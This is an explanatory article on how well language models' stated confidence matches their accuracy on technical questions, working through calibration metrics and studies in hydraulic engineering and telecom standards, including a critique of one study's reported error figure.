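# How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy on technical questions, and what this means for engineering use

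## Confidence, accuracy and how the match between them is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. An engineer can ask such a model for the deflection limit in a design code or the yield strength of an alloy, and also ask for a confidence level. The model will often give a value with "95% sure" beside it. Calibration is how closely these confidences match the share of answers that are right. Weather forecasters and statisticians developed most of the ways to measure it long before language models existed.

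A confidence of 95% is meaningful only as a frequency, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Of all the answers that the model marks 95% on similar questions, about 95 in 100 should be right. An engineer who knows that this holds can plan for the errors. Two hundred such values, used without checking them against the code, will include about ten wrong ones, which may be acceptable for a rough estimate but not for a pressure vessel. If only 75 in 100 are right, about fifty of the values will be wrong. The confidence also has to vary between answers. If a model attaches 95% to everything, the engineer can't use the figure to choose which of the two hundred values to look up.

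### Where a confidence comes from

There are three ways to get a confidence out of a model: its token probabilities, its own statement, and the agreement between repeated answers.

At each step of writing, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The token probability is the one assigned to the token it actually produced. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve directly as the confidence. A team that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on its own machines has access to all these probabilities, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out, but customers of the large commercial services mostly do not. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI had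 by June 2026 withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of working before they answer), Google had switched them off for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic had never offered them. A customer who requests them from OpenAI may get the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", as reported in a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). Even within one company's range, access now depends on the model variant or the serving configuration, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

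Even when an engineer can see token probabilities, they apply to the wording of an answer rather than the value it expresses. "250 MPa" and "0.25 GPa" are the same yield strength, but a model that is unsure which to write will give each a fairly low probability, even if it is sure of the strength. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave much the same reason for expecting calibrated probabilities only when the model sees the answer options before it chooses.

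Training can also make a model's confidence less informative. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. They compared raw models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether the question was hard or easy, so their confidence hardly varied. Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, the result depended on the maker. gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weigh several options in their working, kept it spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain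 this, but the makers do not disclose enough to test that.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out on request, such as "95% sure". Some studies instead ask for a rating, say from 1 to 10, which ranks answers but isn't a probability. Asking for stated confidence works with any chat service and takes a single call. However, the model generates the number as text, and nothing ties it to the model's internal probabilities. Müller and colleagues found that their models tended to give the same few high values, and that in the instruction-tuned models these values were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did slightly better on the hardest sets.

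Those models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and some commercial models do much better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full scale, and the share of its answers that were right rose with its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether they were right. So stated confidence can indicate accuracy, but whether it does depends on the model.

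Agreement across samples measures confidence by how often the model repeats an answer, rather than by what it writes about its own certainty. The team asks the model the same question ten or fifty times, with the usual randomness in its output, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If eight of ten runs give 250 MPa, the confidence is 80%. Any chat service allows this, but it costs ten or fifty times as much as asking once. A person or program also has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for a number and harder for a paragraph about a clause and its exceptions. An ambiguous question can also make the answers vary, regardless of what the model has learned. The serious weakness is that a model can make the same error every time. If it learned a superseded edition of a code, it may give the old limit in all ten runs, and its confidence will be 100%.

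### One hundred answers

Suppose a team asks a model 100 questions, records its stated confidence in each answer, and looks up the correct values. The model states 95% confidence on 80 questions and gets 60 of them right. It states 60% confidence on the other 20 and gets 10 right, so its overall accuracy is 70%.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence p:

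P(answer is right, given confidence p) = p

Here p takes two values, and neither meets the condition. Answers given with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, and answers given with 60% confidence are right 50% of the time. The simplest summary is overconfidence, the average confidence minus the accuracy. The average confidence is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88% and the accuracy is 70%, so the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

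A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each group of answers. In this case, the points are 75% accuracy at 95% confidence and 50% accuracy at 60% confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. A large gap may come from only three answers, so it helps to print the number of answers next to each point.

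The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the 100 answers, the ECE is 0.80 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.20 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18. This equals the overconfidence because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups. If confidence were too high in one group and too low in the other, the gaps would partly cancel in the plain average but not in the ECE.

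The Brier score works on single answers and needs no groups. With p for the confidence, and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 60 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025 + 10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 23.4, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.234. A lower score is better. The 20 wrong answers at 95% account for 18.05 of the 23.4.

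Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure has an unhelpful name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), and a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right answer has the higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are tied)

The 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 10 = 600 of them, and the two tie in 60 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 1,300. Counting each tie as half gives (600 + 650) / 2,100, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

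Now take a different model that also gets 70 of the 100 right but attaches 70% to every answer.

| Measure | Confidence 95% or 60% | Confidence always 70% | Same two groups, relabelled 75% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 18 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The model that always gives 70% has a perfect ECE and the better Brier score of the two, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. With the overconfident model, a team that has time for 20 look-ups can check the answers with 60% confidence and will find 10 errors, compared with about 6 if it checks 20 answers at random. The last column shows the overconfident model after recalibration, which replaces a model's raw confidences with the accuracies observed on questions with known answers. The AUROC stays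 at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed, and the Brier score falls to the lowest of the three.

The flat 70% is an extreme case of a problem that occurs in practice. Müller and colleagues caution that when confidences fall in a narrow range near the model's average accuracy, the ECE can look excellent even though no threshold on those confidences would be useful. Recalibration does not help in that case, because there are no useful differences between the confidences to build on. The measures also often disagree in less extreme ways. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141), but Opus 4.5 had the lower Brier score (0.149 against 0.183) and was more accurate. A vendor that calls one model "better calibrated" than another therefore needs to name the measure it used.

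### Groups and small samples

The 100 answers fall into two groups because the model used only two confidence figures. Real confidences can take a hundred values or more, so whoever computes the ECE has to choose the group boundaries. Guo and colleagues divided the scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with the same number of predictions in each. These choices change the result. If 18 of the 20 answers at 60% had been right, the ECE with two groups would be 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.22. With all 100 answers in one group, it would be |0.78 − 0.88| = 0.10, because the underconfident answers would offset the overconfident ones.

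*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes that using too few, wide groups can understate the calibration error, as happened in its experiments with 15 groups, and that the variance within each group grows as the number of groups increases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) adds that when the sample is small, using many groups leaves too few answers in each to estimate its accuracy.

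The noise raises the ECE on average, because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, which cannot cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 95% confidence on 80 questions and 60% on 20 would have an average ECE of about 0.03. If its 100 answers were instead spread evenly over ten groups, with confidences from 50% to 95%, the average would be about 0.10. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the grouped ECE as biased upwards. The paper's own estimator uses no groups. It fits a recalibration curve on some of the answers and measures how much the curve improves the score on the rest. On average, the resulting estimate is no higher than the true error.

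By the same arithmetic, a calibrated model would be right on 12 of the 20 answers it gave at 60% confidence, give or take about 2, so the observed 10 is consistent with good calibration. It would be right on 76 of the 80 answers it gave at 95%, also give or take about 2, and the observed 60 is far below that. The team in the example can be confident that 95% is too high on questions like these, but it still knows almost nothing about whether 60% is accurate.

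### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is q, and the model gives p. The expected Brier score for that answer is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For the 80 answers that were right 75% of the time, a confidence of 95% gives an average score of 0.2275, and a confidence of 75% would give 0.1875.

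Replacing the square with the absolute difference between p and y is enough to make the score improper. The same answers then score 0.375 on average at a stated confidence of 75%, which matches their accuracy, but 0.25 at a stated confidence of 100%. Since lower is better, a developer who trained or selected models on that score would be rewarding overconfidence. The ECE is not proper either, since a model can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

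The formula also explains the second-to-last row of the table. Averaged over all answers, (p − q)² is the calibration error and q(1 − q) is the error that would remain after perfect recalibration. Berta and colleagues set out this split for proper scores in general. The two parts are 0.034 and 0.200 for the overconfident model in the example, and 0 and 0.21 for the flat 70%. The overconfident model's figures therefore contain slightly more information, but its total score is worse because they are badly scaled.

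Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they are comparable only on the same questions. A model that is right 99% of the time and always gives 99% confidence scores about 0.01, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Random guessing provides a useful baseline: on four-option questions, guesses at 25% confidence score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models tested by ffrench-Constant and colleagues had higher (worse) scores than this, although all five were right more than half the time and random guessing is right only a quarter of the time.

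### Early history

This background work predates current language models. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for the US Weather Bureau, where people worried that forecasters were "hedging", or choosing forecasts to suit the scoring system. His score added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 (best) to 2 and was twice the modern figure. Ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30% chance of rain. He also published a table of 85 forecasts with the kind of numbers a reliability diagram now plots. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. In 2017 Guo and colleagues studied calibration in modern neural networks. On one set of images, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially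 overconfident. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models' calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, up to their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Versions trained further on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but a simple adjustment of their probabilities corrected most of the problem.

### Questions without options

When an engineer asks for a clause limit without listing possible answers, the response can take many forms, and commercial services often don't provide token probabilities for measuring confidence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, measured calibration in this setting for five commercial models of early 2026. They asked a model each question 50 times, had another model group the answers by meaning, and used the share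 of answers in the largest group as the confidence. For comparison, they also asked the model to state its confidence in every run and averaged the results.

Using the same runs to choose the most frequent answer and to measure agreement tends to overstate agreement, because the largest group in a sample is often large partly by luck. A model that is evenly split between two answers has a true agreement of 50%, but in ten runs the more frequent answer will appear 6.2 times on average, giving a measured agreement of 62%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using half of the runs to choose the answer and the other half to measure how often it occurs. The correction lowered the ECE for every model on every set of questions, usually by 0.01 or 0.02.

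The table shows their results on SimpleQA. Its questions are short and factual, so it is the closest of their three question sets to looking something up in a standard. The agreement column uses the split-half method.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
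| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Agreement had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The design counts against stated confidence because Wang and colleagues entered 100% where a model failed to give a readable figure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception in the table, as its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than its agreement was. Its answers agreed with one another about 83% of the time but were right 48% of the time, so it repeated many of its errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the five models got between 5% and 21% right, agreement was still the best available measure but a poor one, with an ECE between 0.44 and 0.67.

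This seems to conflict with Müller and colleagues, who found agreement well calibrated across models and question sets and called it the most reliable method they tested. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Theirs had either a numerical answer to work out or options that the model judged one at a time as correct or incorrect. Calculation errors tend to produce different wrong numbers, which lowers the agreement, whereas a wrongly remembered fact comes back the same each time. Training may matter too. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found good calibration on open-ended questions when they grouped sampled answers by meaning, but they did so in base models, before any instruction tuning. In engineering use, ten matching calculated results for a beam deflection are better evidence than ten matching recalled values for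 a clause limit.

Open-ended answers also need a grader, whose mistakes affect the measurement. Müller and colleagues used only questions with unambiguous answers for that reason. If a grader wrongly fails 5 correct answers out of every 100 answers, the model is unchanged but its measured accuracy drops by 5 points. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE also rises by 0.05.

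## Hydraulic engineering: two models rate their answers to 4,000 questions

Hydraulic engineers design and run dams, levees, canals and hydropower stations. Their work relies on physics and on national standards and laws, which they have to know or look up. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shan et al., 2025) tested 16 models on questions from the whole field and had two of them rate their confidence in each answer.

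The test, Hydro-SE Bench, has 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Of these, 2,700 have one right option, and the other 1,300 require the model to pick every correct option. The questions cover nine subfields, including hydrology, geotechnical engineering, power systems and industry standards. Some test basic concepts, such as the function of a settlement joint. Others test engineering applications, such as quality control for the filter layer of an earth-rock dam. The rest require reasoning or calculation. One example gives a basin of 2,916 km² and a unit hydrograph, which is the river flow over time that a set depth of runoff produces. The model has to find that depth from six-hourly flows that add up to 11,475 m³/s. Multiplying this total by the 21,600 seconds in six hours gives about 248 million m³ of water, or 85 mm over the basin.

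Experts collected or wrote 1,592 of the questions. Language models generated the rest from passages in textbooks, standards, laws and statistical yearbooks, using the experts' questions as examples. At least three experts then reviewed each question, not counting its author.

Some doubtful questions may have survived the review. One published example gives the flow area (120 m²) and wetted perimeter (45 m) at the downstream end of a river reach and asks for the average hydraulic radius of the reach. The options include 2.67 m, the value at the downstream end, and "Cannot be calculated", which is arguably the better answer because an average also requires data from the upstream end. When physics faculty and their graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), correcting the grading and repairing or dropping flawed questions raised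 the score on one benchmark from 61.0% to 87.2%. If Hydro-SE Bench has similar flaws, its accuracy figures are too low and the models look more overconfident than they are.

The ten large commercial models got between 74% and 80% of the questions right. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came first with 79.6%, GPT-5 fifth with 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last with 73.6%. The four models ahead of GPT-5 were all Chinese, and Hu and colleagues think the language of the test may have helped them. The six small open models ranged from 41% to 68%, with GLM-4-32B at the top. Its maker, Zhipu AI, employs two of the paper's authors. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher.

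### How often the top rating was wrong

For the confidence test, Hu and colleagues took the most accurate model from each group, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-4-32B. Each model saw the question, the options and the answer it had chosen earlier, and had to return only a whole number from 1 to 5. The prompt defined 1 as the lowest confidence and 5 as the highest, but left the values in between undefined. It also didn't identify the answer as the model's own.

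GLM gave a 5 to 81.4% of the questions and was right on 74.4% of those. When it gave a 4, it was right only 34.8% of the time. Together with its overall accuracy of 67.9%, these percentages are enough to work out roughly where its errors fell:

| GLM's rating | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,256 | 2,422 | 834 | 74.4% |
| 1 to 4 | 744 | 294 | 450 | 39.5% |
| All | 4,000 | 2,716 | 1,284 | 67.9% |

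An engineer who accepts every answer that GLM gives the top rating of 5 will accept 834 wrong answers, about one in four of those accepted. These make up 65% of all GLM's errors. Accepting only the 5s raises accuracy from 68% to 74%, a small gain for setting aside almost a fifth of the answers.

The lower ratings are more useful as a sign of which answers to check first. Checking all 744 answers rated below 5 would uncover 450 errors, compared with about 240 in 744 answers picked at random. But even if an engineer corrected all 450, 21% of the full set would still be wrong. Treating the ratings as either "5" or "below 5" gives an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

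The table also suggests that, below the top rating, a higher rating from GLM did not reliably indicate a better answer. The answers it rated below 5 were right 39.5% of the time overall, but those it rated 4 were right only 34.8% of the time. Unless some answers received no rating, those rated 1, 2 or 3 must, as a group, have been right more often than those rated 4.

DeepSeek was better calibrated. It gave fewer 5s than GLM (71.2%), although it was right more often. For ratings from 3 to 5, its accuracy rose with the rating and stayed close to Hu and colleagues' diagonal for perfect calibration, though it was slightly overconfident. At the lowest ratings it was underconfident, with more right answers than perfect calibration would imply.

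DeepSeek's ratings averaged higher on right answers (4.64) than on wrong ones (4.15), as they should. But an engineer would need to know how often a 5 was wrong, and these averages don't show that. Given DeepSeek's accuracy and its share of 5s, the same averages are possible whether 4% of the 5s were wrong or 23% were.

Hu and colleagues attribute part of DeepSeek's advantage to its larger size, but the two models also differ in maker and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. DeepSeek's higher accuracy also accounts for some of the difference. If both models had rated every answer 5, and a 5 meant certainty, GLM would have been overconfident by 32 percentage points and DeepSeek by 20.

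### A rating of 4 is not 80%

To call a model overconfident, we need a probability to compare with its accuracy, and a rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability. Psychologists long ago noticed this problem with people's confidence ratings. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early observation that individuals "place very different meanings on the degree of confidence". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, but anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the event happens.

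Hu and colleagues do not say which probability each rating stands for. They describe their line of perfect calibration only as accuracy rising with confidence. Calculating an ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, requires choosing a probability for each rating, and several choices are reasonable. The table applies four of these choices to GLM's 4s and 5s. The last column shows how much the 5s alone add to the ECE, which is their share of all answers (0.814) times their gap.

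| How to turn a rating into a probability | 4 becomes | 5 becomes | Gap at 4 | Gap at 5 | Added to ECE by the 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 5 | 80% | 100% | 45 points | 26 points | 0.21 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 75% | 100% | 40 points | 26 points | 0.21 |
| Use the middle of each fifth of the scale | 70% | 90% | 35 points | 16 points | 0.13 |
| Use the accuracy observed at each rating | 35% | 74% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

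GLM's answers and ratings are the same in every row. The last row shows recalibration, which brings the error to zero by construction, so a fair test of it needs new questions. It is also the only row whose probabilities come from evidence rather than a convention.

The choice of mapping also affects the underconfidence at the bottom of the scale. If the ratings run evenly from 0% to 100%, a 1 means the answer is certainly wrong, but a pure guess on a question with four options and one right answer is correct 25% of the time. A model that sensibly gave its guesses a 1 would therefore look underconfident by 25 points. If a 1 meant 20%, it would look underconfident by only 5 points. This could partly explain DeepSeek's underconfidence at low ratings.

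The safest results to take from a study that used a rating scale are those that do not depend on any mapping. For example, a quarter of the answers GLM rated 5 were wrong, whatever a 5 stands for, and the AUROC uses only the order of the ratings.

The choice of scale can also change the ratings themselves. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models the same questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and changed only the range of numbers for the confidence. They converted each rating to a probability by its position in the range:

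probability = (rating − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at about 81% throughout, but its ECE was 0.09 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.05 on the 0-to-20 scale, and 0.08 on the 0-to-100 scale. Converting the ratings to percentages probably explains part of this difference. The top two ratings on the 0-to-5 scale convert to 80% and 100%, so a model that is right 90% of the time at some level of certainty will be off by 10 points with either rating. Every model also separated right from wrong answers worst on the 0-to-5 scale, according to a measure of discrimination from psychology. Hydro-SE Bench used an even shorter scale, with five values instead of six.

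A longer scale doesn't by itself turn ratings into probabilities. On the 0-to-100 scale, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, which resembles GLM's record with its 5s. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still gave numbers near the top instead of spreading out over the new range, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled to 0.16. The prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence at all, so 80 should have meant middling confidence, but the models evidently did not adjust fully to the new range.

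### Calculations and codified rules

Accuracy on Hydro-SE Bench and the gain from using a larger model both varied by subfield. The table gives the averages for six of the nine subfields. The gains allow for rounding.

| Subfield | Ten commercial models | Six small open models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power systems | 83% | 62% | 21 points |
| Hydraulics and river dynamics | 79% | 56% | 23 points |
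| Geotechnical engineering | 75% | 53% | 22 points |
| Engineering safety and management | 71% | 59% | 13 points |
| Industry standards | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Background knowledge | 70% | 53% | 17 points |

The large models did worst on industry standards and background knowledge, 13 points below their score on power systems. The small models scored about the same on both. The large models' lead over the small ones was much smaller on rules than on physics. Zhipu AI's large model, GLM-4.5, beat its small one, GLM-4-32B, by 14 points on hydraulics but scored lower on standards, 64% to 69%.

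A likely reason is that better reasoning helps a model calculate a runoff depth from the definition of a unit hydrograph, but the spacing a standard requires between sampling sections in a dam's filter layer has to be learned from the current edition. The results by question type fit this explanation. Average accuracy on reasoning and calculation rose from 50% for the small models to 78% for the large ones, while on engineering applications it rose from 55% to 73%.

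The division between physics and rules is not clean, though. Background knowledge includes facts that are neither, such as the name of China's largest freshwater lake. Models scored highest on power systems, even though some of those questions are about how Chinese practice classifies transformer grounding. Hu and colleagues blame frequent revisions and specialised terms for the low scores in the weak subfields. These subfields all seem to include much content that has to be remembered and cannot be derived.

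Newer models have improved on physics, and they can also do well on multiple-choice questions about rules. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* found near-perfect accuracy on well-defined student problems. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, which differs from codes elsewhere. The commercial models got between about 80% and 90% of 400 multiple-choice questions right when the prompt named Hong Kong.

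Results were less encouraging for open questions on the same code. Local architects and fire engineers rated the accuracy of written answers from five of the model versions, and the averages were only about 57 to 65 out of 100. The scale gave partial credit, such as 80 for citing a real but irrelevant clause and 30 for invented content, so these scores are not the percentage of answers that were right. Even so, they suggest that choosing the right limit from a list is easier than supplying it. Hydro-SE Bench has only multiple-choice questions, so its 70% on standards may overstate the accuracy an engineer would get when asking about a clause without offering options.

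Hu and colleagues reported confidence only for all the subfields together, so their results don't show whether a model's confidence falls on the subjects where its accuracy falls. DeepSeek was right on 71% of questions about standards and 85% of those about power systems. If it gave fewer 5s on standards than on power systems, an engineer could perhaps use the same acceptance threshold for both. If it gave as many, its 5s on standards would probably be wrong more often than the pooled results suggest. Qiu and colleagues did not measure confidence.

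*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025), an earlier chemistry test, offers a little evidence by subject. It also used ratings from 1 to 5, although its models rated their ability to answer a question and not a particular answer. On questions about the standard hazard pictograms for labelling chemicals, a codified system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings averaged 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong. A reader could fairly take such low ratings as a warning about the subject, but could hardly use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4's ratings gave no such warning on seven questions about the safety of compounds. It gave a rating of 1 to the only question it got right and an average of 4 to the six it got wrong. Seven questions are too few to establish a pattern, and both models are now old.

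## Telecom standards: asking a model to review its own answers

Telecom engineers depend on written specifications. Those from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, define how phones and networks exchange data. O-RAN specifications define open interfaces, so that an operator can combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. In April 2026, Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested whether a model's confidence ratings on questions about such specifications become more reliable if the model reviews each answer several times after writing it.

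The study used Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, in versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (4B, 12B and 27B). The questions came from three multiple-choice sets. TeleQnA has 10,000 general telecommunications questions. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of them come from research publications and 30% from standards or overviews of standards. ORANBench draws on a collection of 13,952 questions about 116 O-RAN specifications. srsRANBench covers the code of srsRAN, open-source software for running a mobile base station.

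### One rating or several reviews

The usual way to get a rating is to ask for everything at once. The model picks an option, explains its choice and rates its confidence from 1 to 5, all in one response. Saenko and colleagues used this as their baseline. Their own method, which they call Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling (CoT stands for chain of thought), separates the answer from the rating:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
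2. In several separate calls, the model reviews that answer and reasoning. Each review contains a written critique and a score from 1 to 5.
3. A program takes the mean of the scores and uses it as the confidence.

In one published example, the model's single rating of its answer was 5, but the mean rating from its reviews was 1.66. If ratings from 1 to 5 correspond evenly to confidence from 0% to 100%, the confidence falls from 100% to about 17%.

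The separation will probably help, because a model that has just argued for option 3 produces its rating as a continuation of that argument. Saenko and colleagues suggest that this leads smaller models to stand by their mistakes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) supports this with a more controlled experiment. It showed models identical answers, either as their own earlier response or as part of the user's message, and asked for their confidence as a percentage. On general-knowledge questions, presenting the answer as the model's own raised average confidence by 12 points for Gemma 3 4B, 32 for Gemma 3 27B and 11 for the commercial model GPT-5.2.

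A separate review is not enough by itself. In the hydraulic engineering test, GLM-4-32B also rated its answers in a separate prompt that didn't identify them as its own, and it still gave 81% of them the top rating. That prompt asked only for a number, whereas Saenko and colleagues also ask for a critique and repeat the review. Either difference could affect the ratings.

Averaging produces a finer scale, since the mean of three scores from 1 to 5 can take 13 values instead of five. It also smooths out random variation between reviews, but it cannot remove errors that all the reviews share, and reviews by the same model are likely to share many. Repeated scores may also vary little. In *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 27B answered 105 questions from a wireless communications textbook, then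 scored its own answers repeatedly from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of the scores was below 1 in over 80% of cases. The model could see the correct solution when scoring, which probably made its scores steadier than those of a model working from memory. Still, if three reviews give nearly the same score, the second and third take more computation but add little information.

### What the baseline error measures

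Three models and three question sets make nine combinations. Saenko and colleagues report a lower ECE for all nine:

| Model and question set | ECE with a single rating | Reported reduction | ECE after the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ORANBench | 0.800 | 88% | about 0.10 |
| 4B, TeleQnA | 0.400 | 73% | about 0.11 |
| 4B, srsRANBench | close to 1 − accuracy | 26.5% | about three-quarters of the baseline |
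| 12B and 27B, all three sets | close to 1 − accuracy | 17% to 44% | 56% to 83% of the baseline |

The last column follows from the two before it. In the seven combinations covered by the bottom two rows, the baseline ECE is almost exactly one minus the model's accuracy. A model that rated every answer 5 would produce the same result. With a confidence of 100% throughout, all the answers fall into one group, and the formula for the ECE reduces to

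ECE = |accuracy − 1| = 1 − accuracy

So for these seven, the baseline ECE is essentially the error rate, which indicates that the single ratings were nearly always at the top of the scale and carried almost no information about which answers were wrong. Gemma 3's ratings were therefore less informative than those of GLM-4-32B, whose answers were more often wrong when it rated them lower.

It also makes the baseline very easy to beat. If a model is right 70% of the time and always claims certainty, its ECE is 0.30. Reductions of 17% to 44% would bring that down to between about 0.25 and 0.17. Rating every answer 70%, as one model did in the earlier worked example, would bring it close to zero without any review. A lower ECE is therefore not enough to show that the reviews find errors, because lowering the ratings across the board would have the same effect.

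Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results give a reason to take this possibility seriously. Presenting an answer as the user's lowered the models' confidence in both right and wrong answers, and their confidence did not clearly distinguish the two in either format.

### The 88% reduction

The study's headline result, a reduction in ECE of up to 88%, comes only from the 4B model on ORANBench. The model answered 69.3% of these questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the reported baseline ECE of 0.800.

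Overconfidence alone can't explain them. If the model had claimed certainty on every question, its ECE would have been 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. To go higher, it must also have been underconfident on answers that were right. If its ratings were all 4s and 5s, which convert to 0.75 and 1.0, there is a limit to how far this can go. The worst case has every wrong answer at 1.0 and every right answer at 0.75:

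largest possible ECE = 0.307 × (1 − 0) + 0.693 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.307 + 0.173 = 0.480

Any other distribution of 4s and 5s gives a smaller value, whatever groups the calculation uses.

Allowing the full range of ratings makes 0.800 possible, but only with a very odd pattern. Even if the model gave full confidence to all its wrong answers, they would contribute just 0.307. The right answers would have to contribute the other 0.493, so their average confidence could be at most

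1 − 0.493 / 0.693 = 0.29

That is a rating of about 2 out of 5. Such a model would be certain when wrong and doubtful when right. Saenko and colleagues interpret the 0.800 as extreme overconfidence, but it cannot be that at this accuracy. Either the figure is a mistake or they calculated it differently from the other results.

If the true baseline was 0.307, as it would be for a model that always claims certainty, and the ECE after the reviews was about 0.10, the reduction would be 69%, still much larger than the 17% to 44% in the seven consistent combinations. But the ECE after the reviews presumably comes from the same calculation as the reported baseline, so it is not safe to rely on it either.

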